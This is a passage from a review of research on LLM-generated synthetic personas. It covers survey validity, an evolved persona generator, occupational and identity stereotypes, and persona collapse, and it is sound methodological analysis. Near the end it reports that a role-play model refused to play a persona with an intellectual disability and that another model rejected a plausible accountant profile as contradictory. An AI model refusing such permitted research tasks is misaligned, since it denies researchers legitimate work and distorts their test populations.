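Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, gave each of two models about 8,000 profiles from the same collection and compared the answers with a national survey on media use. For attitudes to new technology, scored from 1 to 5, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) was 71% of the human value with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with EXAONE, a Korean model. Gemini gave the top score in fewer than 0.5% of its answers, so with that model the collection had hardly any strong enthusiasts for new technology.

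Kim and Cho appear to contradict the other two studies on whether a longer profile helps. For each combination of sex and age band, they measured the error in the simulated share of people using services such as YouTube. The average error was 18 percentage points for Gemini and 15 for EXAONE with the full profile, compared with 22 for both with only sex and age band. They conclude that the life story adds useful information. However, the full profile also adds the person's province, occupation and education, which could account for some or all of the improvement. Jang and colleagues kept education and region in both versions and found no benefit from the story. Kim and Cho also mention a survey simulation in Seoul in which the story made the match worse.

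An error of 15 points is worse than the 11.6-point error from ignoring the personas and assuming that every group behaves like the national average.

Longer profiles may even make personas more alike inside a model. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that the internal states of one Qwen model differed less between personas with many attributes than between personas with only an age and a gender.

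### Opinions that fit together too well

As with demographics, a collection can have the right totals for every question but the wrong combinations of answers. A real voter may be conservative on taxes, want strict climate laws and have no view on banks. Political scientists describe most people's belief systems as loosely constrained, meaning that one opinion is a poor predictor of another.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, checked whether personas' opinions are as mixed as real people's. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the personas as among the real people. A persona's party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers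 as a real person's did. Personas from the same party also differed too little from one another, with 41% to 91% of the spread found among real party members.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, produced the most extreme figures. This does not prove that better models are worse at the task, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once and so could make the answers fit together, while the other two models answered each question separately.

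Increasing the randomness of the answers, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding a life story all weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer less consistently. Bang and colleagues found this by measuring test-retest reliability, the correlation between a respondent's answers to the same question on two occasions. One of their surveys had asked real people the same questions again after ten days. With a Qwen model and these remedies, the personas' reliability was only 33 to 59% of the human level. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the correlations rose again.

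Erratic answers can make a collection of personas look more diverse than it is. If 25 copies of one persona answer a questionnaire at random, their scores will differ, and a diversity measure will count them as different people. Only a second round of questions would show that each copy's answers also change from one round to the next.

Bang and colleagues had more success with differences that stay fixed. For each persona, a program draws how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and on which issues they depart from their party. The profile contains sentences such as "You rarely follow politics. You form opinions issue by issue". Personas who follow politics less depart from the party line more often, as political scientists have found in real voters. After an adjustment to each party's published totals, the best version with Qwen had correlations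 between unrelated issues that were 1.1 times the human value and reliability that was 95% of the human level on one survey. It was still further from real people than two groups of real people were from each other, and it helped GPT-6.1-Sol only partly.

### A generator that aims for the whole range

Unlike these survey studies, Paglieri and colleagues aim for support coverage with their persona generator. They want it to include rare people, such as a distrustful user with severe symptoms, whom a mental health chatbot has to handle well.

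They did not write this generator by hand. They had a search program improve its code in a loop:

1. **Write questionnaires.** Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a few words on a subject and four established psychological questionnaires as examples. It describes a setting, proposes two or three traits (the "axes") and writes statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. This produced 50 questionnaires, on subjects from plant-based diets in India to Viking warriors' views of Valhalla. The search used 40 of them, and the other ten served as a final test.
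2. **Generate personas.** A candidate generator writes 25 personas for each questionnaire in two stages. The first stage decides roughly who each person is and where they stand on every axis. The second expands each of these sketches into a full profile. It can handle all 25 at once, because the first stage has already made them different.
3. **Collect answers.** Gemma 3 27B plays each persona. Before it answers, it works out what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The program wipes the persona's memory after every question so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
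4. **Score the answers.** Each persona becomes a point in the space of traits, and the six diversity measures, including coverage and convex hull volume, show how well the 25 points fill it.
5. **Change the code.** Gemini 2.5 Pro sees some of the profiles with their scores and rewrites part of the generator. A system called AlphaEvolve manages the process, keeps the best programs and starts the next round.

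The search ran for 500 rounds on ten separate "islands", each with its own line of programs. About every 100 rounds, the system replaced the programs on the worst islands with copies from the best ones. Testing each candidate took 1,000 personas and 10,000 answers. Using the finished generator takes little compute, since it needs only steps like the second one.

### What the search kept finding

The search started from three hand-written generators. The first wrote formative memories for each persona, from childhood onwards, and the second did the same in small batches. In the third, the program chose positions on the axes using quasi-random numbers, which are spread more evenly than ordinary random ones, and the language model only put those positions into words. After about 100 rounds, all the surviving generators descended from the third.

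Invented childhoods also disappeared quickly. One of the original generators produced a persona called John, who remembers his father sitting silently beside him on a golf course after a bad shot. That memory gives a model little help in deciding what John thinks about automation. The successful generators instead described how a person acts. The best one overall wrote a paragraph of first-person reasoning, the best one for convex hull volume wrote rules of the form "if this happens, then I do that", and the best one for coverage described a person's motives and sense of what is appropriate. The published examples of all three also give the persona's scores on the axes as numbers, as in the profile of Elias.

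The researchers partly guided the search toward this result. In each round, Gemini received one of about 25 suggestions they had written, and five of these were to replace the memories with something else, such as core beliefs or a list of dos and don'ts. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the winning programs reflect these suggestions. Another suggestion was to add opinions about the axes to every profile "to ensure they are measurable by questionnaire".

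The preference for quasi-random numbers is more informative, because the memory-based programs had the same chance to win. It also agrees with the other evidence. NVIDIA draws ages from a statistical model because language models get them wrong, and Bang and colleagues used a program to choose their personas' departures from the party line. Li and colleagues found that the drift grew as the language model made more of these choices. It seems that language models can describe an unusual person quite well but rarely pick one.

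### How much better the evolved generator is

On the ten questionnaires that the search had not used, Paglieri and colleagues compared the best generator with four simpler methods. These are the results for 100 personas per questionnaire:

| Method | Coverage | Convex hull volume | Average distance between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 0.59 | 0.68 | 3.07 |
| Asking a model for diverse personas | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.35 |
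| Formative memories | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron-Personas, drawn at random | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Only a name | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.74 |

The evolved generator leads in all three columns, but its lead over a plain request for diversity depends on the measure. Its convex hull is nearly twice as large, so it produces more extreme people, though its coverage is only slightly higher. The plain request did better on another of the six measures, the KL divergence from an evenly spread set, at 20.7 compared with 26.8 (lower is better). The evolved generator's figures all come from a single run of the search, which was too expensive to repeat, so another run might have found a somewhat better or worse generator.

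The comparison puts Nemotron-Personas at a disadvantage. The ten test questionnaires cover subjects such as knights at Camelot, the Salem witch trials, nomads in Mongolia and job losses to AI in 2035. The other methods either created personas for each setting or specified only a name. The Nemotron personas are present-day Americans whose hobbies and career goals are irrelevant to settings such as Valhalla, so it is unsurprising that they gave similar answers.

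A personality test makes for a fairer contest, since it suits people from any setting. It also allows a comparison with real people. Paglieri and colleagues used nearest neighbours to compare 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken a Big Five test:

| Group | Share of the human range reached |
|---|---|
| Personas with only a name | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% |
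| Best evolved generator | 62.9% |
| Other real people | 91.1% |

The evolved generator's lead over Nemotron-Personas is much smaller here, at 11 points. One reason may be that NVIDIA's program draws Big Five scores for its personas before any language model is used. The gap between the evolved generator and real people is 28 points, so a search designed only for diversity still missed a large part of the variety among the 1,000 people, who were not selected for being unusual. The real scores probably come from the Open-Source Psychometrics Project, an archive of online personality tests that the study cites. People who take such tests for fun are not a random sample of humanity, so the true range may well be wider.

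### Jokes, car crashes and two products

Questionnaire answers are only stated preferences, and Paglieri and colleagues ask whether a persona who claims to be funny would tell a funny joke. They had 25 personas each tell a joke to friends. Personas from the simpler methods repeatedly told the same few jokes, about skeletons, atoms or a snail that walks into a car dealership. The evolved generator's personas told a wider range, including one that compared a debate about whether to call something a recession to arguing over the brand of a life raft on the *Titanic*.

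In the scene after a car crash, the simpler methods produced polite, cooperative people, while the evolved generator produced both extremes. In one conversation, two drivers insult each other until one demands the police and the other tells him to waste their time. In another, the drivers worry about each other's nerves, and one considers offering a comforting biscuit. When the researchers compared embeddings of the texts, the evolved generators' texts were more diverse in both scenes, but the results were noisy. During the search, diversity on questionnaires rose steadily, while diversity in these scenes showed no equally clear upward trend. A generator that gets better at varying stated opinions therefore does not necessarily get better at varying behaviour.

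Paglieri and colleagues ran two stress tests with imaginary products, PlateMate and MoveMate, ten times each with different random seeds. These tests come closest to what a company would do with such personas. The results for Nemotron-Personas dropped on MoveMate, an assistant that plans a move to London. A random American has no particular reason to notice what is wrong with a plan for living in London, and a British collection of the same kind might have done much better. The drop therefore supports writing personas for the product, but it is weak evidence about the range of opinions in the collection.

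### Does covering the range cost realism?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that the evolved generator does not produce caricatures, even though it looks for extremes, and that covering the range also brings the personas closer to real people. Their main evidence is that 98% of its personas fall within human bounds on the Big Five test, meaning that each persona's scores are close to those of at least one real person. The additional variety therefore did not come from impossible personalities. They also had a judge model rate the personas.

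The argument has some force, because ordinary personas are unrealistic in the opposite direction. If a method reaches only 28% of the human range, making its personas more varied is likely to make them more realistic too. But the 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. The personas with only a name did even better on this measure by giving middling answers. With 100 personas, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. And the judge model's ratings can't replace people's opinions. Paglieri and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

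Each added trait also multiplies the number of personas needed to cover every combination. If we score each trait low, medium or high, two traits have 3² = 9 combinations and three have 3³ = 27, so 25 personas are roughly enough to include each one. The Big Five have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 100 personas can include at most 41% of them. A safety test may need even more traits, such as trust in doctors, loneliness, impulsiveness, and whether the person is drunk.

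The evidence for realism is also limited because nearly all of it comes from the models themselves. Gemini wrote the questionnaires, and Gemma wrote the profiles and then answered as the people in them. If Gemma misrepresents how distrustful people think, the same error will appear in both the profile and the answers, and the scores will still look excellent. Only the Big Five comparison checks the scores against those of real people. Even this test was not completely new to the system, since a Big Five questionnaire was one of the four examples that Gemini had received.

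Whether coverage costs realism depends partly on what should be realistic: the collection as a whole, or each person in it.

A collection that deliberately covers the range of opinions evenly distorts how often those opinions occur together. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of real people trust doctors but don't believe in miracle cures, 40% believe in miracle cures but don't trust doctors, 10% do both and 10% do neither. The correlation between the two opinions is then −0.6. A generator that fills the space evenly makes each of the four groups 25% of the personas, and the correlation becomes 0. Bang and colleagues found the opposite problem, opinions that fit together too well. Weighting the personas can correct the distortion if the real shares are known. It hardly matters to a tester who only wants to find failures, because people who trust doctors and also believe in miracle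 cures exist, and they may be exactly the ones to whom a chatbot gives bad advice.

It is much less clear whether broad coverage makes individual personas less accurate. Models seem able to follow a personality they are given. In *The Personality Trap*, personas generated from real personality scores had similar scores as a group when they took a personality test. But when the researchers exaggerated a trait such as neuroticism, the answers to questions about it became less consistent with one another. A generator built for coverage also adds personas with rare patterns of answers, and according to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), personas match human answers less well for people with rare patterns than for people with common ones.

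## Which stereotypes do generated personas carry?

Some stereotypes in generated personas exaggerate how strongly two traits go together in the population. For example, housekeepers are nearly always Hispanic. Others appear when a group's descriptions use fewer and more predictable details than those of other people. Black people, for example, are often described as "resilient".

Neither is the same as having too many or too few members of a group. Suppose a population and two invented collections each contain equal numbers of nurses and engineers, with these shares of women:

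| | Population | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Engineers | 15% | 35% | 2% |
| Both together | 52.5% | 65.5% | 50.5% |

In collection A, the odds of being a woman (women divided by men) are three times the real odds in both jobs. The collection therefore has too many women, but a nurse's odds are still 51 times an engineer's, as in the population. In collection B, the overall share of women is nearly right, but a nurse's odds are about 4,900 times an engineer's. Someone who only counted the women would find the error in collection A but miss the stereotype in collection B.

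### One gender per job

In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. They made each request in a separate conversation so that a model could not balance one profile against earlier ones. They compared more than 1.5 million profiles with official labour statistics for 2023.

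Within most occupations, the generated profiles had almost no variety in gender, so asking for more electricians mostly produces more men. In the median occupation, the most common gender accounted for all profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini.

The majority gender among the personas was usually the real majority in that occupation. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it was the opposite one, and in 20 of those 27, most personas were women in a job that men dominate. Women are 23% of American chefs but between 59% and 100% of the chef personas, depending on the model. They are 85% of Gemini's software developer personas, compared with 20% of real software developers. These personas contradict the stereotype, but a collection in which every chef is a woman still lacks gender variety.

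On average, the Hispanic share of personas was 17 percentage points higher than in the labour statistics, and the Asian share was 12 points higher. The Black share was 9 points lower and the White share 31 points lower. The gap for White personas is probably overstated, because the labour statistics can count a worker under more than one label, for example as both White and Hispanic, whereas fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one.

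The excess of Asian personas comes mostly from stereotypes about a few professions, which raise the average. In a typical occupation, three of the four models had too few Asian workers, by about 3 to 4 percentage points. But Mistral's share of Asian biologists, for instance, was 87 points above the real one. Similarly, the share of Hispanic housekeepers was about 48 points too high across the four models. Even Gemini, which otherwise came close to real-world racial variety, made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

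The models also removed a real association between gender and pay. In the occupations with enough data, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Among the personas from three of the four models, the median gap was zero. A tester checking whether a chatbot gives underpaid women good advice on salary negotiations would find few such women in a collection like this.

None of these four models is current, but newer models are not necessarily better. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. They measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with social class, education, occupation and interests, using Cramér's V rescaled so that 1 is the conventional threshold for a strong association. The average was 0.68 for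 GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5. The score for sexual orientation and occupation rose from 0.67 to 1.16. In nearly all the models, gay, lesbian and bisexual personas clustered in creative jobs, and few were engineers.

Cao and colleagues compared the personas with a hypothetical population whose traits are unrelated, so real people would not score 0 either. The scores show that traits are more strongly associated in GPT-5's personas than in GPT-4o's, but not how far either set is from reality.

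A developer can change how often a group appears without changing the stereotypes about it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied a small version of OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. They asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant multiplied the odds that a worker was a woman by 3.14, much as in collection A. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

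The cause is unclear. The texts used in the first of these stages contain only 7.7% more female words than male words and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men.

### From a personality score to a sexual orientation

*The Personality Trap* looked for stereotypes in personas generated from answers to a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism, and a tendency to present oneself too favourably. The researchers took 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had produced in an earlier study while simulating students. Five models turned each set into a biography and filled in the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, politics, job and home. The researchers then repeated the process after changing the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for neuroticism or for psychoticism,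 without changing the other scales.

| Model | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum neuroticism | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 40% | 94% | 29% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 1% | 99% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

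GPT-4o's 30% in the original personas reflects how common the group is, while the jump to 94% reflects which personality the model attaches to the group. The share of progressives among GPT-4o's personas also rose, from 35% to 98%.

Psychologists associate high psychoticism with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers know of no study linking it to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a pathology. A milder explanation is that the models may be reproducing a stereotype about unconventional people. A maximum score on the questionnaire means agreeing that marriage is old-fashioned "and should be done away with", preferring one's own way to the rules, and being willing to take drugs with strange effects. One of GPT-4o's personas with this score is Alex Carter, a non-binary freelance artist in Portland who finds marriage outdated and has never cheated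 or taken advantage of anyone. Alex seems unconventional rather than disturbed. One could test this explanation by changing the six answers one at a time. Whichever explanation is right, testers who use two of the five models will get almost only LGBTQ+ personas with this personality.

### Marked words and flattened groups

The prose of generated personas can also carry stereotypes. In 2023 Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky proposed finding these through marked words, which are significantly more common in texts about one group than in texts about a default group, such as White people or men. The term comes from linguistics, where the "marked" form is the one people feel they have to specify, as in "a female engineer". In another paper from that year, Cheng and colleagues called a simulation a caricature if it exaggerates the features that set a group apart.

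In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the marked-words method to 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies as members of each group, with 100 answers to each prompt. Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least variety, measured by the distances between embeddings. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also scored poorly. Male personas were among the most varied.

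The most frequent marked words included "resilience" for Black women and men, "faith" for Middle Eastern women and men, and "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women. "Heritage" appeared for most non-White groups. The words for White men included "beer", "stubble" and "computer". Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for the other groups.

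Lutz and colleagues argue that generated self-descriptions should not differ much by race or gender, because there is little evidence that real ones do. But they did not collect real self-descriptions for comparison, and some people do write about their heritage. A count of marked words may therefore include genuine differences as well as stereotypes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models with people and reported in 2025 that models flatten identity groups, meaning that a model's answers on behalf of a group are more alike than those of the group's real members.

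Training may affect groups unequally. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender, the raw version of OLMo 3 wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Further training made the stories about men considerably more varied but had no clear lasting effect on those about women, so the stories about men ended up more varied.

Flattening also happens when a persona belongs to two groups. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models predict how groups such as Black Republicans would answer 15 American opinion surveys. Among real people, the effects of two identities roughly add up. For example, if being Black moves opinion on a question by 10 points and being Republican moves it by 15 in the same direction, Black Republicans differ from the average by about 25.

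The models mostly behaved as if they had received only one of the two identities. In 75 to 81% of cases, the error for a pair of identities resembled the error for one of them more than it resembled the sum of both errors. Chance makes this figure hard to interpret, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos simulated the two extremes for GPT-4o mini. It would have scored 40% if it combined identities perfectly and 84% if it always dropped one. It actually scored 78%, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same. Telling a model to take both identities into account did not help. The models most readily dropped race and religion, the identities that affect real opinions most.

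This contrasts with the self-descriptions, where race is prominent. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a persona can talk a lot about her heritage and still express the opinions of a generic member of her party.

The wording of the prompt affects both the personas' marked words and their survey answers. Lutz and colleagues compared three ways of stating an identity and three ways of assigning the role. Marked words were rarer when the prompt gave a name ("Ms. Hernandez") instead of a label ("a Hispanic woman"), or when it presented the identity as answers in an interview. The interview format also brought survey answers somewhat closer to those of real people. Names did not do this with the model that matched real answers best. One reason may be that a model sometimes doesn't recognize the identity a name is meant to suggest. The surname in "Mr.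 Jeanbaptiste" was chosen to suggest a Black American, but the resulting persona was a history enthusiast from Paris. This persona has fewer marked words because it no longer describes a member of the intended group.

### When two traits always come together

Suppose a company tests a mental health chatbot with 100 invented personas. Half are in distress and half are calm. Because of a stereotype in the persona generator, all the distressed personas are non-binary and none of the calm ones are. The chatbot fails 40% of the distressed personas and 5% of the calm ones. It may handle distress badly, it may treat non-binary people worse, or it may fail only when the two coincide:

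| | Distressed, non-binary | Distressed, male or female | Calm, non-binary | Calm, male or female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | 40% | No personas | No personas | 5% |
| **Only distress matters** | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| **Only identity matters** | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| **Only the combination matters** | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three explanations fit the measurements, and each requires a different fix. The two traits are confounded, and ten thousand more personas from the same generator would not help because the two middle columns would stay empty.

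Real generators usually produce a few exceptions, which makes the problem one of cost. If two traits have a correlation of *r* and their effects add up, the variance of each estimated effect is

1 / (1 − *r*²)

times what it would be with unrelated traits. Take 500 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original personas and 500 with maximum psychoticism. At the rates in *The Personality Trap*, about 16 of the original personas are LGBTQ+, and about 5 of the others are heterosexual. The correlation between the personality and the identity is 0.96, so a tester needs about 12 times as many conversations to separate their effects with the same precision. With GPT-4o the correlation is 0.66, and fewer than twice as many are enough.

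### Choosing the traits before writing the text

A solution that takes less work is to stop the language model from choosing which traits go together. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a program that chooses traits before the text is written, as Nemotron-Personas does with demographics, but draws each trait separately, from probabilities set by the tester. A language model then turns tags such as "female", "conservative", "research assistant" and "sailing" into a description. *PersonaFactory* likewise draws occupation independently of region. In a large enough collection, traits drawn this way are nearly uncorrelated.

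Stereotypes can still return at two points. The first is before the writing starts, when a language model checks each set of tags and discards contradictions and "highly improbable combinations". This check should remove a three-year-old surgeon, but a model that almost never generates female carpenters might remove those too.

The adjectives in persona descriptions also differ by gender. In the 1,000 personas that Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated, "resilient" described women 110 times and men 45 times, and "dynamic" described women 297 times and men 151 times. "Financial" was more common for men, appearing 75 times compared with 46 for women. The researchers call the differences marginal because none exceeds about two percentage points of all the adjectives used. But "dynamic" makes up 4.6% of the adjectives for women, nearly twice the 2.5% for men.

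A tester can also ask a model for personas that break stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used 72 model-written personas, each meant to be stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral for a given occupation. This guarantees some unusual combinations, but they depend on which traits the model generates as counter-stereotypical. If the model makes every counter-stereotypical carpenter a woman who does ballet, those personas will share a new stereotype.

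Filters work on finished profiles. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise stereotypical passages. The caregivers and specialists interviewed for the project wanted portrayals that balance ability and challenge, and the researchers conclude that human feedback remains essential. A filter that reads one profile at a time can catch a demeaning sentence, but it cannot catch an excessive association, because that is a property of the whole collection. Of the 1,000 housekeeper personas, 999 are Hispanic, and such a filter would pass them all because there is nothing wrong with any one housekeeper being Hispanic.

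Drawing traits independently also removes real associations, such as the one between old age and widowhood in the invented town, and this can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's real users are both unemployed and in distress, but only 1.2% of independently drawn personas are. If the chatbot fails half of this group and 2% of everyone else, the true failure rate is about 3.4%, but the test would measure about 2.6%.

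To also find the cause of the failures, a tester can use equal numbers of personas for each of the four combinations of employment and distress and compare the failure rates. Weighting these rates by each combination's real share, as in the eating-disorder example, gives the 3.4%.

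## Do different profiles produce different behaviour?

Different profiles produce different behaviour when the task depends on something the profile states. For example, a persona described as vegan usually orders a vegan dish such as chickpea curry. On other tasks, simulated users differ much less than their profiles do. Some of the remaining difference is due to chance and would appear even if a tester ran the same persona many times.

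### Differences between personas and differences between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so, as with the erratic questionnaire answers, only repeated runs can separate noise from real differences between personas. Suppose that three personas from each of two invented collections talk to a chatbot twice, and the tester counts the personal details that each simulated user discloses:

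| | Collection 1, first run | Collection 1, second run | Collection 2, first run | Collection 2, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Persona B | 5 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Persona C | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Both collections produce the same six numbers, so they look equally varied. But in collection 1, persona C is the most open both times. In collection 2, persona B discloses the most in the first run and the least in the second. The intraclass correlation (ICC) captures this:

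ICC = (*b* − *w*) / (*b* + (*k* − 1) × *w*)

Here *k* is the number of runs per persona, *w* is the variance between runs of the same persona, averaged over the personas, and *b* is *k* times the variance of the personas' averages. For collection 1, *w* = 2 and *b* = 18, so the ICC is 16/20 = 0.8, and about 80% of the variation comes from the personas. For collection 2, *w* ≈ 12.7 and *b* = 2, so the ICC is negative, which counts as zero.

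Published figures vary widely with what the researchers measured. In the experiment in *Stable Personas* (2026), personas had a characteristic at low, moderate or high intensity. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variance in observers' ratings, and repeated conversations only about 7%. The 90% figure is high partly because the experiment compared widely separated levels of a single characteristic. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each persona introduce itself three times and measured features of the writing, such as vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. The average ICC, the share of variation due to persona, ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 across eight models, and in seven of them more than half of the variation was noise.

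Simulated users with different profiles sometimes show hardly any variation in behaviour. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares the first clicks of real and simulated participants in usability tests. The simulated participants had many different personas, but between them they chose only 1.16 different options per task on average.

### A PR manager, with and without the details

Kambhatla and colleagues tested whether Persona Hub's descriptions make text more varied. They first took two sets of prompts that a language model had written by imagining what a Persona Hub persona might ask, and compared them with two sets written by people. The persona-based prompts did worse on all five measures of repetition and similarity. Their *n*-gram diversity, for example, was 2.00 and 1.51, compared with 2.33 and 2.44 for the human prompts. Differences in length may account for some of this gap, but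 the result is still a concern for anyone who wants varied opening messages from simulated users.

They then had models answer 100 creative writing prompts as each of 100 Persona Hub personas. Each persona came in two versions. The full version might be "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and the short version was only its first clause, "a PR manager". To compute a score, they gave each prompt a different persona, measured the diversity of the resulting 100 answers, and repeated this with 100 random pairings. These are the results for *n*-gram diversity, where the human answers scored 3.03:

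| | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| First clause only | 2.85 | 3.23 |
| Full description | 2.84 | 3.26 |

With DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, personas improved four of the five measures and left the fifth unchanged. With Llama, they improved two and made three slightly worse. The full description added little to the effect of its first clause in either model. The reading level of the answers varied a little more between full personas than between short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

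However, the test is not very sensitive. Each score covers answers to 100 different prompts, and those answers would vary a good deal even if one person had written them all. Having 100 personas answer the same prompt would have isolated the effect of the persona better.

Kambhatla and colleagues also compared the content of DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same prompt under the two versions. The mean cosine similarity of the embeddings was 0.79, which they interpret as high overlap. Longer prompts tended to produce more similar answers, perhaps because detailed instructions leave the persona less room to affect the answer. But 0.79 is hard to judge without a baseline from repeated runs with the same full persona. The extra detail changes nothing if those runs also have a similarity of about 0.79, but quite a lot if their similarity is 0.95.

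### Persona collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" for a population whose members have distinct profiles but converge on a narrow range of behaviour. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, social class, medical history and Big Five traits. Ten models played these personas while taking a 44-question personality test, responding to 131 moral dilemmas and introducing themselves. The researchers also had answers to the personality test from 2,058 real people.

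They measure collapse in three ways, treating each persona's answers as a point in a space with one axis per question:

- **Coverage** is the share of the real people who have a persona nearby, using nearest neighbours as Paglieri and colleagues do.
- **Uniformity** compares the distances between personas with the distances from random points to the nearest persona. The result, called the Hopkins statistic, is about 0.5 for a random scatter and close to 1 for tight clusters.
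- **Complexity** is the number of independent directions in which a persona differs from its neighbours. If 2,000 personas were strung out evenly along a line through the whole space, they would look widely and evenly spread, but their complexity would be 1.

These are the results of the personality test for the real people and four of the models:

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
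| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained to play literary characters, collapsed most plainly, choosing the midpoint of the five-point scale 84% of the time. Qwen3-4B reached most of the human range, but its personas differed from one another in about half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, looks the most diverse on the last two measures, but its answers were mostly unlike those of any real person and only weakly related to the traits in the profiles. It also had the lowest ICC in the self-introductions, 0.17, so much of its variety is probably noise.

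The models' ranking changes with the task. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most varied answers of all ten models, while with Qwen3-4B all the personas agreed on 17 of the 131 questions. Xiao and colleagues sensibly conclude that a test on one task can be misleading about another. But they describe repeated runs only for the self-introductions, so some of CoSER-Llama-8B's variety on the dilemmas may be random too.

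Xiao and colleagues also report that the models that follow the profiles most closely produce the most exaggerated personas. In every model whose test scores closely tracked the assigned traits, personas high in a trait and those low in it were more than six standard deviations apart. The researchers compare this with two standard deviations, which counts as very large in personality research. That comparison is too strict, because the groups are extreme by design. Splitting real people into thirds on a normally distributed trait already puts the top and bottom thirds about four standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each third. The highest figure for a model, 15.7, is exaggerated by either standard.

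### Which attributes survive

Xiao and colleagues searched the self-introductions for words that revealed each assigned attribute. Averaged over the ten models, 89% of the texts revealed the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 60% the political views, 33% the age and 25% the social class. A keyword search misses hints, such as a neighbourhood or a job that implies poverty. Even so, a tester who wants to know how a chatbot treats poor users should check that the simulated ones ever mention money.

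For the moral dilemmas, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from politics, gender, country and social class. Gender accounted for 57% of the demographic effect in Claude Haiku 4.5, and social class for 59% in Qwen3-4B. In most of the other models, no single attribute dominated. The researchers describe the variation as following coarse demographic stereotypes, but even in the model where the effect was largest, the four attributes together explained only about 2% of the variation. The prompt's instruction to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer" may have contributed to this small effect, since it is close to asking each persona to set its own views aside.

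### Personas that a model refuses to play

Some profiles produced no behaviour because the model rejected them. HER-32B, a role-play model, sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Another time, a model rejected an accountant profile as contradictory. It reasonably objected that an accountant would not have "no education", but it also objected that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not fit "a stable accounting career". Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles because some accountants are neurotic and disagreeable.

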